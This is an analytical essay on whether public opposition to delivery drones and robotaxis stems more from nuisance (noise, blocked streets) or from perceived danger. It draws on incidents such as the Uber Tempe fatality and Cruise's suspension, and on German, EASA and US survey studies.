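Counting towns by the official reason for a restriction can be seriously misleading if lawyers persuade towns worried about safety to cite noise instead. Suppose 100 towns restrict drones, 50 mainly because residents hate the noise and 50 mainly because residents fear crashes. If the first 50 all cite noise and lawyers persuade 45 of the others to do the same, the official records will show 95 restrictions about noise and five about safety. A researcher would conclude that nuisance caused 95% of the restrictions, when it caused half.

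When the deciding body can act only on safety, as with Pennsylvania's exception for hazards and San Francisco's appeals to the state, the official ground is biased toward safety instead. It is better evidence of who had the power to decide than of why people were upset.

The most useful cases are those in which officials could cite either nuisance or danger, as city councils often could with sidewalk robots. Toronto's ban, the ban proposed in San Francisco and the refusal to allow expansion in Chicago's 1st Ward all rested at least partly on obstruction or accessibility, and none relied on a record of injuries. Cities therefore act on obstruction even when they could cite safety, which supports the nuisance explanation.

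These cases are limited evidence because "accessibility" includes some danger and sidewalk robots are slow and light. A council equally free to regulate drones, which can fall on people, might well base its restrictions on safety.

The FAA has power over both the noise and the safety of drones. In July 2026 it determined that commercial delivery drones like Amazon's would not have a "significant impact" on the environment, according to TechSpot, but it has also opened several investigations into delivery drone crashes. It thus took danger more seriously than nuisance, the opposite of what happened with sidewalk robots. But its choices reflect its own priorities more than the public's, because Congress has told it to bring drones into the national airspace and its noise threshold is far above what delivery drones usually produce.

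Residents' own complaints are better evidence of why they object than either kind of ruling, especially complaints made before anyone hired a lawyer. A council may be unable to act on fear of a crash, but residents can still mention it. In Portland, the neighbors' early objections were mostly about noise, privacy and the environment, and *Amazon delivery drones* (Quinn, 2026) adds health and livability. Neither list includes crashes, though some people may have had them in mind when they said "health". In Austin, residents who called 311 about Cruise reported both near hits and blocked traffic, according to the Austin Monitor (2023). This evidence is thin, but it suggests that people object to drones mainly as a nuisance, and to robotaxis as both a nuisance and a danger.

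As a campaign goes on, the wording of complaints becomes less useful for finding out why people object. Kirchmeier reports that neighborhood leaders in Portland met on October 14 to plan for Amazon's possible return, and discussed land-use law and whether drone noise would break the standards of the city's Noise Review Board. Portlanders who complain about noise after that meeting may be sincere, but they also know that a noise complaint could work.

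### Jobs, surveillance and having no say

Objectors also give reasons other than nuisance and danger, most clearly jobs, as in San Diego's campaign for local control of robotaxis. Transport unions also opposed the FAA's proposed drone rule, but their federation, TTD, argued that the rule's lower standards for staff, aircraft and pilots would threaten the national airspace. Many members of TTD's unions fly aircraft or direct air traffic, so they have reason to worry about both safety and work. But the FAA regulates safety and has no mandate to save jobs, so the unions had an incentive to object on safety grounds, much as a city has an incentive to cite noise when it writes a restriction.

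Surveillance worries people even when a machine isn't in their way. An Austin resident who saw Cruise's cars in the neighborhood told 311, "I feel like I am being surveilled," and asked, "Am I?" *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union and Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) argues that people can't tell what a drone overhead is recording or who will use the recordings, so they will assume it is watching them. Both groups campaign for privacy, but they quote a 2020 FAA warning that commercial drones would have very limited prospects if people felt unsafe around them or had "persistent fears" of intrusion into their private lives.

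Others object that nobody consulted them. Representative Maxine Dexter told Kirchmeier that residents deserve "a meaningful voice before flights begin". Kaye found that some officials acted early on drones because they regretted responding slowly to technologies such as rideshares, e-scooters, data centers and automatic license plate readers. Their regret can lead a town to restrict drones even if its residents are only mildly worried.

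Nuisance may be the real complaint, with people who are already annoyed adding other objections to strengthen their case. There is some evidence for this. The neighbors of Waymo's lot in San Francisco seem to have stopped objecting when the honking stopped, though the cars and their cameras stayed. In Richardson, Kristi Graham complained about drones flying over the backyard where her family swims. She told reporters that Amazon then moved the route to the front of the house. If privacy at the pool had been her only concern, the change should have helped a good deal, but she joined residents who are warning other cities about Amazon.

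But the reply doesn't hold in other cases. If people were adding arguments for effect, we would expect them to choose ones that the deciding body can use. Privacy is one, since the FAA lets cities legislate on it. Lost jobs are almost useless as a legal ground against a drone or a robotaxi, yet people still raise them. San Diego's transit board raised them before the city had much experience of blocked streets. A silent robotaxi that never blocked a street would threaten a taxi driver's income just as much.

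Having no say is harder to separate from nuisance. People find the same noise more annoying when they have no control over it, so residents who weren't consulted may be more annoyed by each flight. If so, consultation could reduce annoyance without changing the sound, and a survey that measured only annoyance would attribute to the noise some of the anger caused by the lack of consultation.

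## Cases where danger cost an operator its permission

Danger has also closed or cut back services, usually by order of a state or national body. Two crashes involving pedestrians, in Arizona in 2018 and California in 2023, harmed the companies responsible more than any noise dispute has harmed Amazon or Waymo.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, but was looking down at a phone.

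The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it discarded her tracked path each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's lane. It recognized an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back the brakes for one more second, in which a car at 43 mph covers 63 feet. Uber had programmed that delay because it was worried about false alarms. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Hard braking from the start of the delay would have cut the speed to perhaps 15 to 25 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold.

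Uber's delay in braking was the opposite error to a robotaxi's needless stop in the street. A regulator that punished companies only for blocking streets would push them to delay braking as Uber did.

Uber stopped its self-driving tests everywhere the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had courted the company, suspended its testing in the state on safety grounds. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May and resumed testing that December on a short route in Pittsburgh. It never put its own self-driving cars back on Arizona's roads, and it sold its self-driving division in 2020.

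Ducey's order applied only to Uber. Waymo kept driving in Chandler, a suburb next to Tempe, and started a paid service there in December 2018. But the crash seemed to frighten people who had no connection to it. AAA, the American motorists' association, found that the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died in a crash that March, so the rise can't be attributed to Tempe alone, but Slovic's theory predicts that fear will jump after distant crashes.

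### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software required after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The requirement to pull over, which is meant to keep stopped cars from blocking traffic, caused much of the danger in this case.

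Cruise staff met officials from California's DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. It also found that the staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and never pointed it out.

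The DMV received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, effective immediately, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state utilities commission suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers the same day. Two days later Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in every other city. The state had let Cruise expand in August, a month after the cone protests and despite hundreds of reports of blocked streets.

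The DMV has restricted driverless cars in California at least three times, and comparing those cases gives a rough idea of how much of this was due to the injury and how much to the concealment.

| Event | Injury | Did the company leave out key facts? | DMV's response | Days from event to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car and fire truck collide, August 2023 | One passenger taken to the hospital | No | Cruise halves its fleet | 1 |
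| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | Serious | Yes, according to the DMV | Driverless permits suspended | 22 |
| Waymo cars enter a freeway closure, November 2026 | None | No sign of it | Cars barred from freeways | 6 |

Only the case involving concealment led to a full suspension. The DMV also took the longest to act in that case, because for ten days it believed that a human driver had caused the crash and that the robotaxi had failed to stop in time. From the full video, officials learned that the car had moved with a person underneath it and that the company had not told them. The suspension order cites both, though either might have been enough.

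The concealment probably did more to lengthen the suspension than to cause it. Any Cruise car could have made the same mistake, so the DMV had good reason to take them all off the road until Cruise fixed the software. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in early November, five weeks after the crash. If Cruise had been honest, it might have been back within months. It lost its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff, and in November 2024 it admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report about the crash. It resumed some driving in other states with people behind the wheel but never ran a driverless passenger service again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it in an increasingly competitive market.

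In a count of places, Cruise's loss of permission in San Francisco belongs under danger, because the company's concealment arose from an injury its car caused. General Motors' decision should not count as a second loss, since it was at least partly commercial.

### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo lost access to California's freeways after incidents that injured no one. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

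The DMV changed Waymo's permit on November 11 and announced the change six days later. Its reason, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), was that repeated incursions into construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return, and the DMV has set no date for that. Waymo has also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that it did so to "evaluate our performance".

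The state acted in six days, but the problem was older. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It later resumed service. The state acted about six months after the May pause, and only after Waymo's own fix had failed.

Waymo lost only part of its permission and still drives on ordinary streets. The case is still strong evidence that danger matters, because a car in a freeway work zone is more than an annoyance, and the state acted on the risk of harm before any worker died. The viral video may have sped up the decision, but the DMV's stated reason was the construction zones.

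### The drone on the garage roof

An Amazon drone crashed in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, on November 20, 2026, after leaving a package in Jim Brennan's backyard, according to Jackson and Cooper (2026), in *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*. CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home* cites the utility company DTE, which said the drone got tangled in an electric line, but Javed and Schwartz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, attribute the crash to a communications cable. The drone ended up on a garage roof, and nobody on the ground was hurt, according to Carmody (2026), in *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information*.

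The FAA opened an investigation within three days (Betz 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*), but apparently has not ordered Amazon to stop flying there. Amazon paused deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, for about two days in October 2025 after two of its drones hit a crane. Kaye notes that crash investigations are increasing in both Britain and the United States. Amazon's drones have so far kept their permission after crashing, which counts against a simple version of the rival explanation, because a falling aircraft is the kind of danger people are supposed to fear.

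In June, before the Michigan crash, people near the Amazon warehouse in Hazel Park, in the same county, were already complaining that the drones were too loud, too low and too frequent, according to *‘Like a flying leaf blower’* (Osborne and Nagel, 2026). Four days after the crash, IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026) reported that the crash had renewed complaints about noise.

If the crash did lead people to complain more about the sound, fear was probably adding to their annoyance. But reporters may just have started listening to residents who had been complaining since June. A count of complaints to the city or to Amazon, by day and by street, would help distinguish these explanations.

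### A cat in the Mission District

On October 27, 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner store in San Francisco's Mission District and that many neighbors knew by name. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away. Security video that The New York Times later published showed a woman crouching beside the stopped car and trying to coax the cat out before the car drove off.

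People left flowers and notes outside the store. Jackie Fielder, the neighborhood's representative on the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a resolution asking the state to let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars, but Waymo kept its permits.

People seem to have been upset by the loss of a particular cat and the lack of anyone to blame. The death was not a nuisance, because it happened once and nobody would call it an irritation. It barely counts as danger either, since injury statistics leave out animals and drivers kill cats every day without prompting a resolution. Fielder argued that a human driver can get out, apologize and be held accountable. If that is the objection, neither a lower crash rate nor a quieter car would answer it.

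### Atlanta's ban on armed robots

Atlanta's city council acted on the danger of lethal AI tools before its police used any, according to Abusaid's *‘Robots with guns’* (2026). In late September 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "autonomous warfare command" for the military. Council member Liliana Bakhtiari responded by proposing to ban Atlanta's police from acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight. The ban would cover drones armed with Tasers, which an executive at the Taser's manufacturer had discussed as a future product, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). Ritchie's *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (2026) reports that the council took up the measure on October 19 and approved it.

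The vote doesn't count as a lost permission, because no operator lost anything. It does show that perceived risk can produce a local ban in about three weeks without any nuisance. An armed police robot scores much higher on Slovic's dread scale than a delivery drone, which may be why a speech about the military was enough to bring about the ban. Refusing to buy something also required no special legal power.

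### Waymo's crash record

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes, with larger relative gains for pedestrians and cyclists. Together, these figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers over the same distance (841 ÷ 0.82) and about 185 for Waymo.

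Waymo has an interest in the result, but independent work supports it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Deaths are harder to compare reliably because they are rare. At the US rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

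Measured danger can't be the main reason people oppose robotaxis, because opposition should then be falling in the cities where they drive most. Instead, San Francisco's residents were souring on them in the summer of 2026, and San Diego's council voted for local control in September. This supports the nuisance explanation, but it supports the fear explanation almost as much. Perceived risk can stay high when danger is low, because people can watch a video of a Waymo trying to get past the highway patrol but can't know whether they would have been hurt in one of the 841 crashes that were avoided.

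Some people also have good reason to worry about risks that the average doesn't show. A road crew on Highway 101 could face a new danger while the drivers around it become safer, and the crash record would still improve. The record also omits delayed ambulances and work-zone incursions that don't end in a collision. Someone who objects to robotaxis for those reasons may be weighing danger sensibly, without disputing Waymo's numbers.

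### Who acts, and how fast

| Case | Who acted | Time to action | Did service return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | | | |
| Uber, Tempe | Governor | 8 days after the crash | Not in Arizona; tests resumed in Pittsburgh after nine months |
| Cruise, San Francisco | State DMV and utilities commission | 22 days after the crash | No |
| Waymo, California freeways | State DMV | 6 days after the first November incident | Not yet |
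| Amazon, Huntington Woods | FAA | Investigation within 3 days | Apparently no order to stop |
| **Nuisance** | | | |
| Waymo's lots, Santa Monica | City, then a county judge | About 20 months after the lots opened | Yes, after 18 days, through a stay |
| Manna, Coolmine | County council | More than two years after flights began in the area | No |
| Amazon, College Station | Company, under pressure from neighbors and the city | More than a year after deliveries began | Amazon planned to move |

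Danger led to action within days or weeks, while nuisance took a year or more. Part of that gap comes from where the count begins. A crash happens on a known date, but noise builds up until somebody complains, so the nuisance cases include months in which few people had yet asked for anything. The freeway case would also look much slower if counted from the first incursion.

Most of the gap is probably real, though, because DMVs and cities have different powers. A DMV can immediately suspend a permit for an imminent hazard and hear the company's objections afterward. A city with a noise complaint usually has to wait for a permit decision or go to court.

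Operators also lost more over danger than over nuisance. Cruise lost its service in several cities and Waymo lost access to the freeways of a whole state, while the nuisance cases in College Station and Coolmine each closed one launch site. A count of places treats Coolmine and Cruise as one loss each, which overstates the importance of nuisance. If each loss were weighted by the number of rides or deliveries it stopped, danger would account for far more than nuisance, mostly because of Cruise.

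An order based on danger can be easier to reverse when the company is honest, because the regulator can say what would count as a fix. Waymo knows it must prove that its cars can recognize a construction zone. In Santa Monica it had no such test to pass, and its many changes at the lots did not satisfy the judge.

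## Whether annoyance predicts opposition better than perceived risk

Regulators have acted faster over danger than over nuisance, but danger may not be what residents mind most. Surveys can test whether opposition depends more on annoyance or on perceived risk, and a German survey about drones seems at first to point to annoyance. Most other surveys measured only one of the two, or sampled people who had never lived near the machines.

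### What "predicts better" means

Suppose a researcher asks everyone near a drone hub for five ratings from 0 to 10: their opposition to the hub (O), their annoyance (A), their perceived risk (P), the benefit they see in the service (B) and their trust in the company and its regulators (T). The simplest model is:

O = a + b₁A + b₂P − b₃B − b₄T + error

The coefficient b₁ is how much opposition rises when annoyance rises by one point and the other ratings stay the same, and the other coefficients work the same way. R² is the share of the variation in opposition that the model accounts for. To compare annoyance with perceived risk, the researcher fits the whole model, then refits it once without annoyance and once without perceived risk. The rating whose removal lowers R² more is the better predictor.

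Simply checking which rating correlates more strongly with opposition is not enough, because annoyance and perceived risk overlap. With only those two in the model, the fit depends on three correlations:

R² = (r_OA² + r_OP² − 2 × r_OA × r_OP × r_AP) ÷ (1 − r_AP²)

In a hypothetical survey, opposition correlates at 0.6 with annoyance and 0.5 with perceived risk, and the two correlate at 0.5 with each other. Together they give an R² of 0.41. Removing annoyance lowers it by 0.16, to 0.25, while removing perceived risk lowers it by 0.05, to 0.36. Annoyance's unique contribution is therefore about three times as large, although its correlation with opposition is only slightly higher. The remaining 0.20, nearly half of what the model explains, is shared by both ratings and can't be divided between them using a single survey. It includes any effect fear has on opposition by making the noise more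 annoying.

The result also depends on how well the questionnaire measures each cause. Suppose a single crude question about noise captures only 60% of the real variation in annoyance. The correlations involving annoyance then shrink to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing annoyance now lowers the share of variation explained by 0.09, and removing perceived risk lowers it by 0.12. Perceived risk becomes the stronger predictor, although nothing about the residents has changed. Several of the surveys below include only one question about noise.

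### Common worries and telling worries

Opinion polls usually report how many people share each worry, but these percentages are a poor guide to which worries distinguish opponents from supporters. In the German survey, 91% of people worried that criminals would misuse drones, and 43% had a negative view of drones. Even if none of the 9% without this worry had a negative view, only 47% of the worried would have one (43 ÷ 91). Knowing that someone worries about crime would therefore raise the estimated chance that they view drones negatively only from 43% to 47%. A worry that half the population shares can distinguish the two groups much better.

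But a worry can reduce support without predicting who is opposed. If everybody in a town smoked, smoking would not predict who got lung cancer there, though it would cause most of the cases. Similarly, a fear of crime that nearly everyone shares might be reducing support for drones across the country.

### The German telephone survey

In spring 2018, a polling institute interviewed 832 people by telephone about civil drones for the German Aerospace Center (DLR). *Drone Acceptance and Noise Concerns* (Eißfeldt and Vogelpohl, 2019) reports that 49% were rather positive about them and 43% rather negative. The interviewers first asked what people associated with the word "drone". About 20% of the answers mentioned danger, accidents or threats, while noise came up only six times among 794 people.

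Interviewers then asked about seven possible worries, in random order. Crime ranked highest at 91%, followed by privacy at 86%. Liability, transport safety, and damage and injury were all between 72% and 75%, animal welfare was slightly lower, and noise was last at 53%.

Worry about noise separated positive from negative attitudes better than any other worry. The odds of a positive rather than a negative view were only about 0.41 times as high among people who worried about noise as among those who did not. For example, if 60% of the unworried were positive, only about 38% of the worried would be. Among people who worried about noise, worry about transport safety was the next best predictor, so danger still mattered, but less than noise.

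End, Vogelpohl and Eißfeldt, in *Gender differences in noise concerns about civil drones*, split the same respondents by sex and got two different answers:

| Group | Worry that best divided attitudes | Negative about drones, if worried | Negative about drones, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 women | Noise | 61% | 43% |
| 430 men | Damage and injury | 40% | 19% |
| The 280 men worried about damage and injury | Noise | 49% | 29% |

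Noise was the only worry that made a significant difference among the women. Among the men, damage and injury mattered most, and noise mattered only for those already worried about damage or injury.

The split by sex also weakens the result for the whole sample. Women were more likely than men to worry about noise (61% against 45%) and to be negative about drones (54% against 33%). In the combined sample, the link between worry about noise and negative attitudes therefore partly reflects whatever else makes women more negative. Women also worried more than men about damage and injury, but the difference was a little larger for noise.

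End and colleagues checked whether women worried more about noise than men because they had less experience of drones, knew less about them or were less interested in technology. Each factor explained at most part of the difference. Among people with the strongest interest in technology, men and women did not differ significantly.

### How the decision tree works

The researchers used Chi-square Automatic Interaction Detection (CHAID), which builds a tree of yes-or-no questions. For each worry, the software compares people who have it with people who don't, and calculates how far their attitudes differ from what chance would produce. It splits the sample on the worry with the strongest result, then repeats the search within each group until no remaining worry makes a significant difference.

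A decision tree suits yes-or-no answers and finds patterns that a single equation would miss, such as noise mattering only to men who fear injury. But it splits on only one variable at a time. If noise predicts opposition slightly better than fear of injury, the tree splits on noise first, and injury may never appear because the first split has already captured most of its effect. A slightly different sample could reverse the order. The model that compares how much fit is lost without each variable would show the two as nearly tied.

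Each split also makes the groups smaller, so a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance. The lack of an injury split among the women therefore does not prove that they were indifferent to injury.

The published p-values are also a little too low. With two groups and three possible attitudes (positive, negative or undecided), the probability of getting a chi-square value of *x* or more by chance is e^(−x/2). For the women's noise split, *x* is 13.57, which gives 0.0011, about a third of the published 0.003. The other published figures are about three times the calculated ones too, so the software seems to have corrected for the three ways of pairing up "worried", "not worried" and a missing answer, but not for picking the best of seven worries. Multiplying by seven as well gives 0.024 for the women's noise split, still below the usual 0.05 threshold, and 0.056 for the men's,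 just above it.

Worry about noise predicted attitudes to drones better than the other six worries in the survey, but still weakly. Guessing that every woman was negative about drones would be right for 216 of the 401 women, while guessing from each woman's worry about noise would be right for about 223. Among the men, both those who worried about injury and those who didn't were mostly positive, so knowing about that worry would not change any guesses. Adding the noise question would correct about four guesses out of 430. Most of what made people like or dislike drones was something other than these seven worries.

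The questionnaire may also have made noise look more important than accidents. It asked one question about noise but three about accidents, covering damage and injury, transport safety, and liability. A person afraid of falling drones might say yes to any of the three, but the analysis compared each with noise separately. A single score for fear of accidents might have predicted opposition better than noise did. On the other hand, the noise question was a crude yes-or-no, which could have made noise look like a weaker predictor, as in the invented example above.

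The outcome was also broader than delivery, since people gave their attitude to civil drones in general, including drones that search for missing hikers. *The acceptance of civil drones in Germany* (Eißfeldt, Vogelpohl and colleagues, 2020) reports that respondents in the same survey clearly approved of rescue flights, but at least half disagreed with flights for parcel delivery. Someone classed as "rather positive" in the tree could therefore still object to a delivery hub near their home.

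### Making people choose

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Study on the societal acceptance of Urban Air Mobility in Europe* (2021) used a method that deals with some of these problems. The study, carried out with the consulting firm McKinsey, surveyed about 4,000 residents of Barcelona, Budapest, Hamburg, Milan, Paris and the Öresund region between Denmark and Sweden. When they ranked their worries about delivery drones, 44% put safety in their top three and 28% put noise. For air taxis, noise and safety were almost level, at 38% and 37%.

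Participants then chose between imaginary futures that differed in safety, noise and the number of aircraft in view, a method called *conjoint analysis*. Because the researchers decide which safety level goes with which noise level, a respondent's fear can't distort the noise rating as it can in an ordinary survey. The choices show how much each feature matters when the others vary independently.

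For delivery drones, 24% of participants would accept even the worst combination of safety, noise and visual pollution, and 20% would reject even the best. Improvements in these three features could win over the remaining 56%. Safety accounted for 23 of those 56 percentage points, more than any other single feature, but the two nuisances, noise and visual pollution, together accounted for 33. For air taxis, noise accounted for 18 points, safety for 16 and visual pollution for 15.

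Safety improvements also mattered less once the drone was as safe as a car. The least safe drone in the exercise was five times as likely as a car to hit a pedestrian. Making it only as dangerous as a car raised acceptance by 12 points. Making it ten times safer than a car added another five points, and making it a hundred times safer added five more. If real delivery drones are already no more dangerous to pedestrians than cars, most further gains in acceptance would come from reducing nuisance.

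These numbers depend heavily on the ranges the researchers chose. Noise ran from a leaf blower, at over 90 decibels, down to a passing bicycle, at about 57. If the loudest option had been a passing car, at 65, noise would probably have mattered much less. EASA also warns that safety may be underrated because people expect the high standards they are used to in aviation. Officials and local groups it interviewed afterward often took safety for granted, and they mentioned noise most often because they expected it to cause the most complaints. People who take safety for granted would not show their fear until a crash.

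EASA added a small listening test in Amsterdam. Twenty people heard 30-second recordings of vehicles over the background sound of a city square, without being told that some were drones and air taxis, and imagined hearing each five times an hour. At the same peak level of 80 decibels, the large drone and one of the air taxis averaged 7.8 out of 10 for annoyance, and the familiar vehicles all scored lower. An air taxi 20 decibels quieter averaged 3.2. Each listener came only once, so the test can't support the agency's expectation that annoyance will fall as people get used to the sounds. The agency itself says that the character of the sound could explain the gap between new and familiar vehicles as well as its unfamiliarity.

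### Studies that left out one cause

*Harmonized Skies* (Stolz, Papenfuß and colleagues, 2024) repeated much of the DLR survey online in spring 2022, with 2,998 people in Germany, Britain, Poland, Spain, the Czech Republic and Austria. People rated ten worries from 1 to 7. Noise was again rated lowest, and privacy and criminal misuse highest. But the researchers averaged all ten worries into one score and tried to predict that score from age, knowledge, income and similar traits. They never used the separate worries to predict attitudes, so the survey does not show whether people who worry about noise are more likely to oppose drones.

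The study by Stolz and colleagues does show how much the worries overlap. The ten ratings had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a set of answers moves together, of 0.909. For ten ratings, that implies an average correlation between any two worries of about 0.5 (0.909 ÷ (10 − 9 × 0.909)), the same as in the invented example at the start. So noise and safety probably share a large part of whatever they explain. The study's data are public, and the missing comparison could be run in an afternoon, though it would cover people's worries about drones they mostly don't live under.

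A German study of attitudes to drone delivery seems to favor perceived risk as the better predictor, mainly because it labels nuisances as risks. It used 819 of 1,000 telephone interviews from January 2020 in a *structural equation model*, which groups several questions into one underlying factor and estimates how the factors affect each other. "Expected risks" had a standardized effect of −0.52 on attitude, against 0.42 for expected benefits. The five risks were noise, stress from drones flying around, a blocked view of the sky, job losses and the loss of contact with delivery workers. None is a risk of injury, and the three that counted most (stress, the blocked sky and noise) are nuisances under the definitions used here.

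The model's measure of attitude included whether people imagined drone delivery to be safe. Expected nuisance therefore predicted an attitude that was partly a judgment of danger, so the model can't be used to compare nuisance and danger as predictors.

A US study made the opposite omission, measuring perceived risk but not annoyance. Saravanos, Verni and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating End-user Acceptance of Last-mile Delivery by Autonomous Vehicles*, recruited 296 people online to read about delivery robots and answer questions, and kept the 262 who passed two attention checks. Usefulness was the strongest predictor of their intention to use the robots, with an effect of 0.388, followed by the opinions of other people (0.179), enjoyment (0.162) and perceived risk (−0.121). Leaving out annoyance makes sense, since the researchers were studying potential customers rather than pedestrians.

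Their results also show that overlap between factors can hide how strongly each is related to intention to use the robots. Perceived risk alone correlated at −0.48 with intention, but its effect shrank to about a quarter of that once the other factors were in the model. Perceived risk also correlated at −0.63 with trust in the technology, which had no significant effect in the model. A reader who saw only the final model could conclude that trust doesn't matter and risk barely does, although both are associated with large differences in intention.

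### Trust as a step on the way

*The Paths to Social Licence to Operate* (Moffat and Zhang, 2014) presents the best-known statistical model of social license, based on surveys that followed residents of an Australian mining region over time. In the model, residents' trust in the mining company predicts their acceptance of mining. Trust in turn depends on the mines' effect on local infrastructure, the quality of residents' contact with company staff, and how fairly residents think the company treats them.

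Trust matters for the comparison because it may be a result of nuisance as well as a separate cause of opposition. A path model multiplies the effects along each route from annoyance to opposition, then adds the routes together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annoyance directly raises opposition by 0.1 and lowers trust by 0.5, and that each unit of lost trust raises opposition by 0.6. The total effect of annoyance is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Suppose also that perceived risk raises opposition by 0.2 and has no effect on trust. Annoyance then has a smaller effect than perceived risk if the researcher controls for trust (0.1 against 0.2), but a larger one if the researcher leaves trust out (0.4 against 0.2).

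Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. An operator would want to know the 0.4 before paying for quieter propellers. A fair test would report the comparison with and without trust, and would measure trust before and after the machines arrive to determine the direction of the effect. Moffat and Zhang's repeated surveys are a better example for drone research than any of the drone surveys above. But their model does not compare fear of accidents with everyday disturbance, and people living near a mine may depend on it for work in a way that nobody depends on a delivery robot.

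### People who live with robotaxis

By 2025 and 2026, pollsters could survey people who shared their streets with robotaxis every day. Most pollsters asked about support or safety, and few seem to have asked about nuisance.

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports a July 2025 poll of 802 San Francisco voters, in which 67% supported driverless cars on the city's roads and 29% opposed them. In September 2023, 44% were in favor and 51% against. GrowSF is a local advocacy group that welcomes the change. The most common reason supporters gave, at 30%, was that the cars are safer than human drivers, and another 16% said they were safer than ride-shares. Perceived safety therefore seems to win people over, which is evidence that perceived risk matters. The pollsters did not ask opponents for their reasons, which might have included blocked streets.

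A 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 voters found that 42% viewed self-driving cars positively, 18% viewed them negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Among progressives, 30% were against the cars, compared with 10% of moderates. That 20-point gap is about as large as the one between German women who did and didn't worry about noise. Some of it may come from concern about jobs, which the simple model of annoyance, risk, benefit and trust leaves out, and from distrust of big companies, which the model only partly captures.

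*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, of whom only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the previous year. Just 9% rated the cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. The other 91% didn't necessarily think them dangerous. Only 17% rated rides with a human driver safe from harassment or crime, so respondents evidently used the word "safe" sparingly. The results also don't show whether people distrusted Waymo or the human drivers around it.

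Other polls ask about permission without separating the reasons for refusing it. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Torontonians would let Waymo test its cars only with a person behind the wheel. In Texas, *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) describes support for self-driving vehicles and demand for stronger safety standards. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy. The concern in these polls is mostly about safety, but a poll that doesn't offer blocked roads as an answer will undercount the people who object to them. When Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) invited readers to send in their own stories, the first one it published was about cars that freeze at minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. An editor chose that story from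 the submissions, so it can't show how common the complaint is.

Questions about safety do not cleanly measure perceived danger, either. *Robots in the City* (2026) asked 25 people in Korea how safe they would feel on various streets with robots. One man in his 20s answered that the robot on a narrow road seemed to be "blocking the way, so it did not feel safe". His rating would count as perceived risk, although he was complaining about obstruction. Another man thought a delivery robot was unlikely to injure anyone but worried that a humanoid robot might malfunction. A survey would need separate questions about injury and obstruction to distinguish the two men's concerns.

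The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Nuisance | Danger | What it tried to explain | Did respondents live with the machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR telephone survey, 2018 | One question on noise | Several questions on accidents | Attitude to civil drones | Mostly not |
| EASA, 2021 | Noise and visual pollution | Risk of hitting a pedestrian | Choices between imaginary futures | No |
| Stolz and colleagues, 2022 fieldwork | One of ten worries | Among the ten worries | The worries themselves | 63% had only seen or heard drones |
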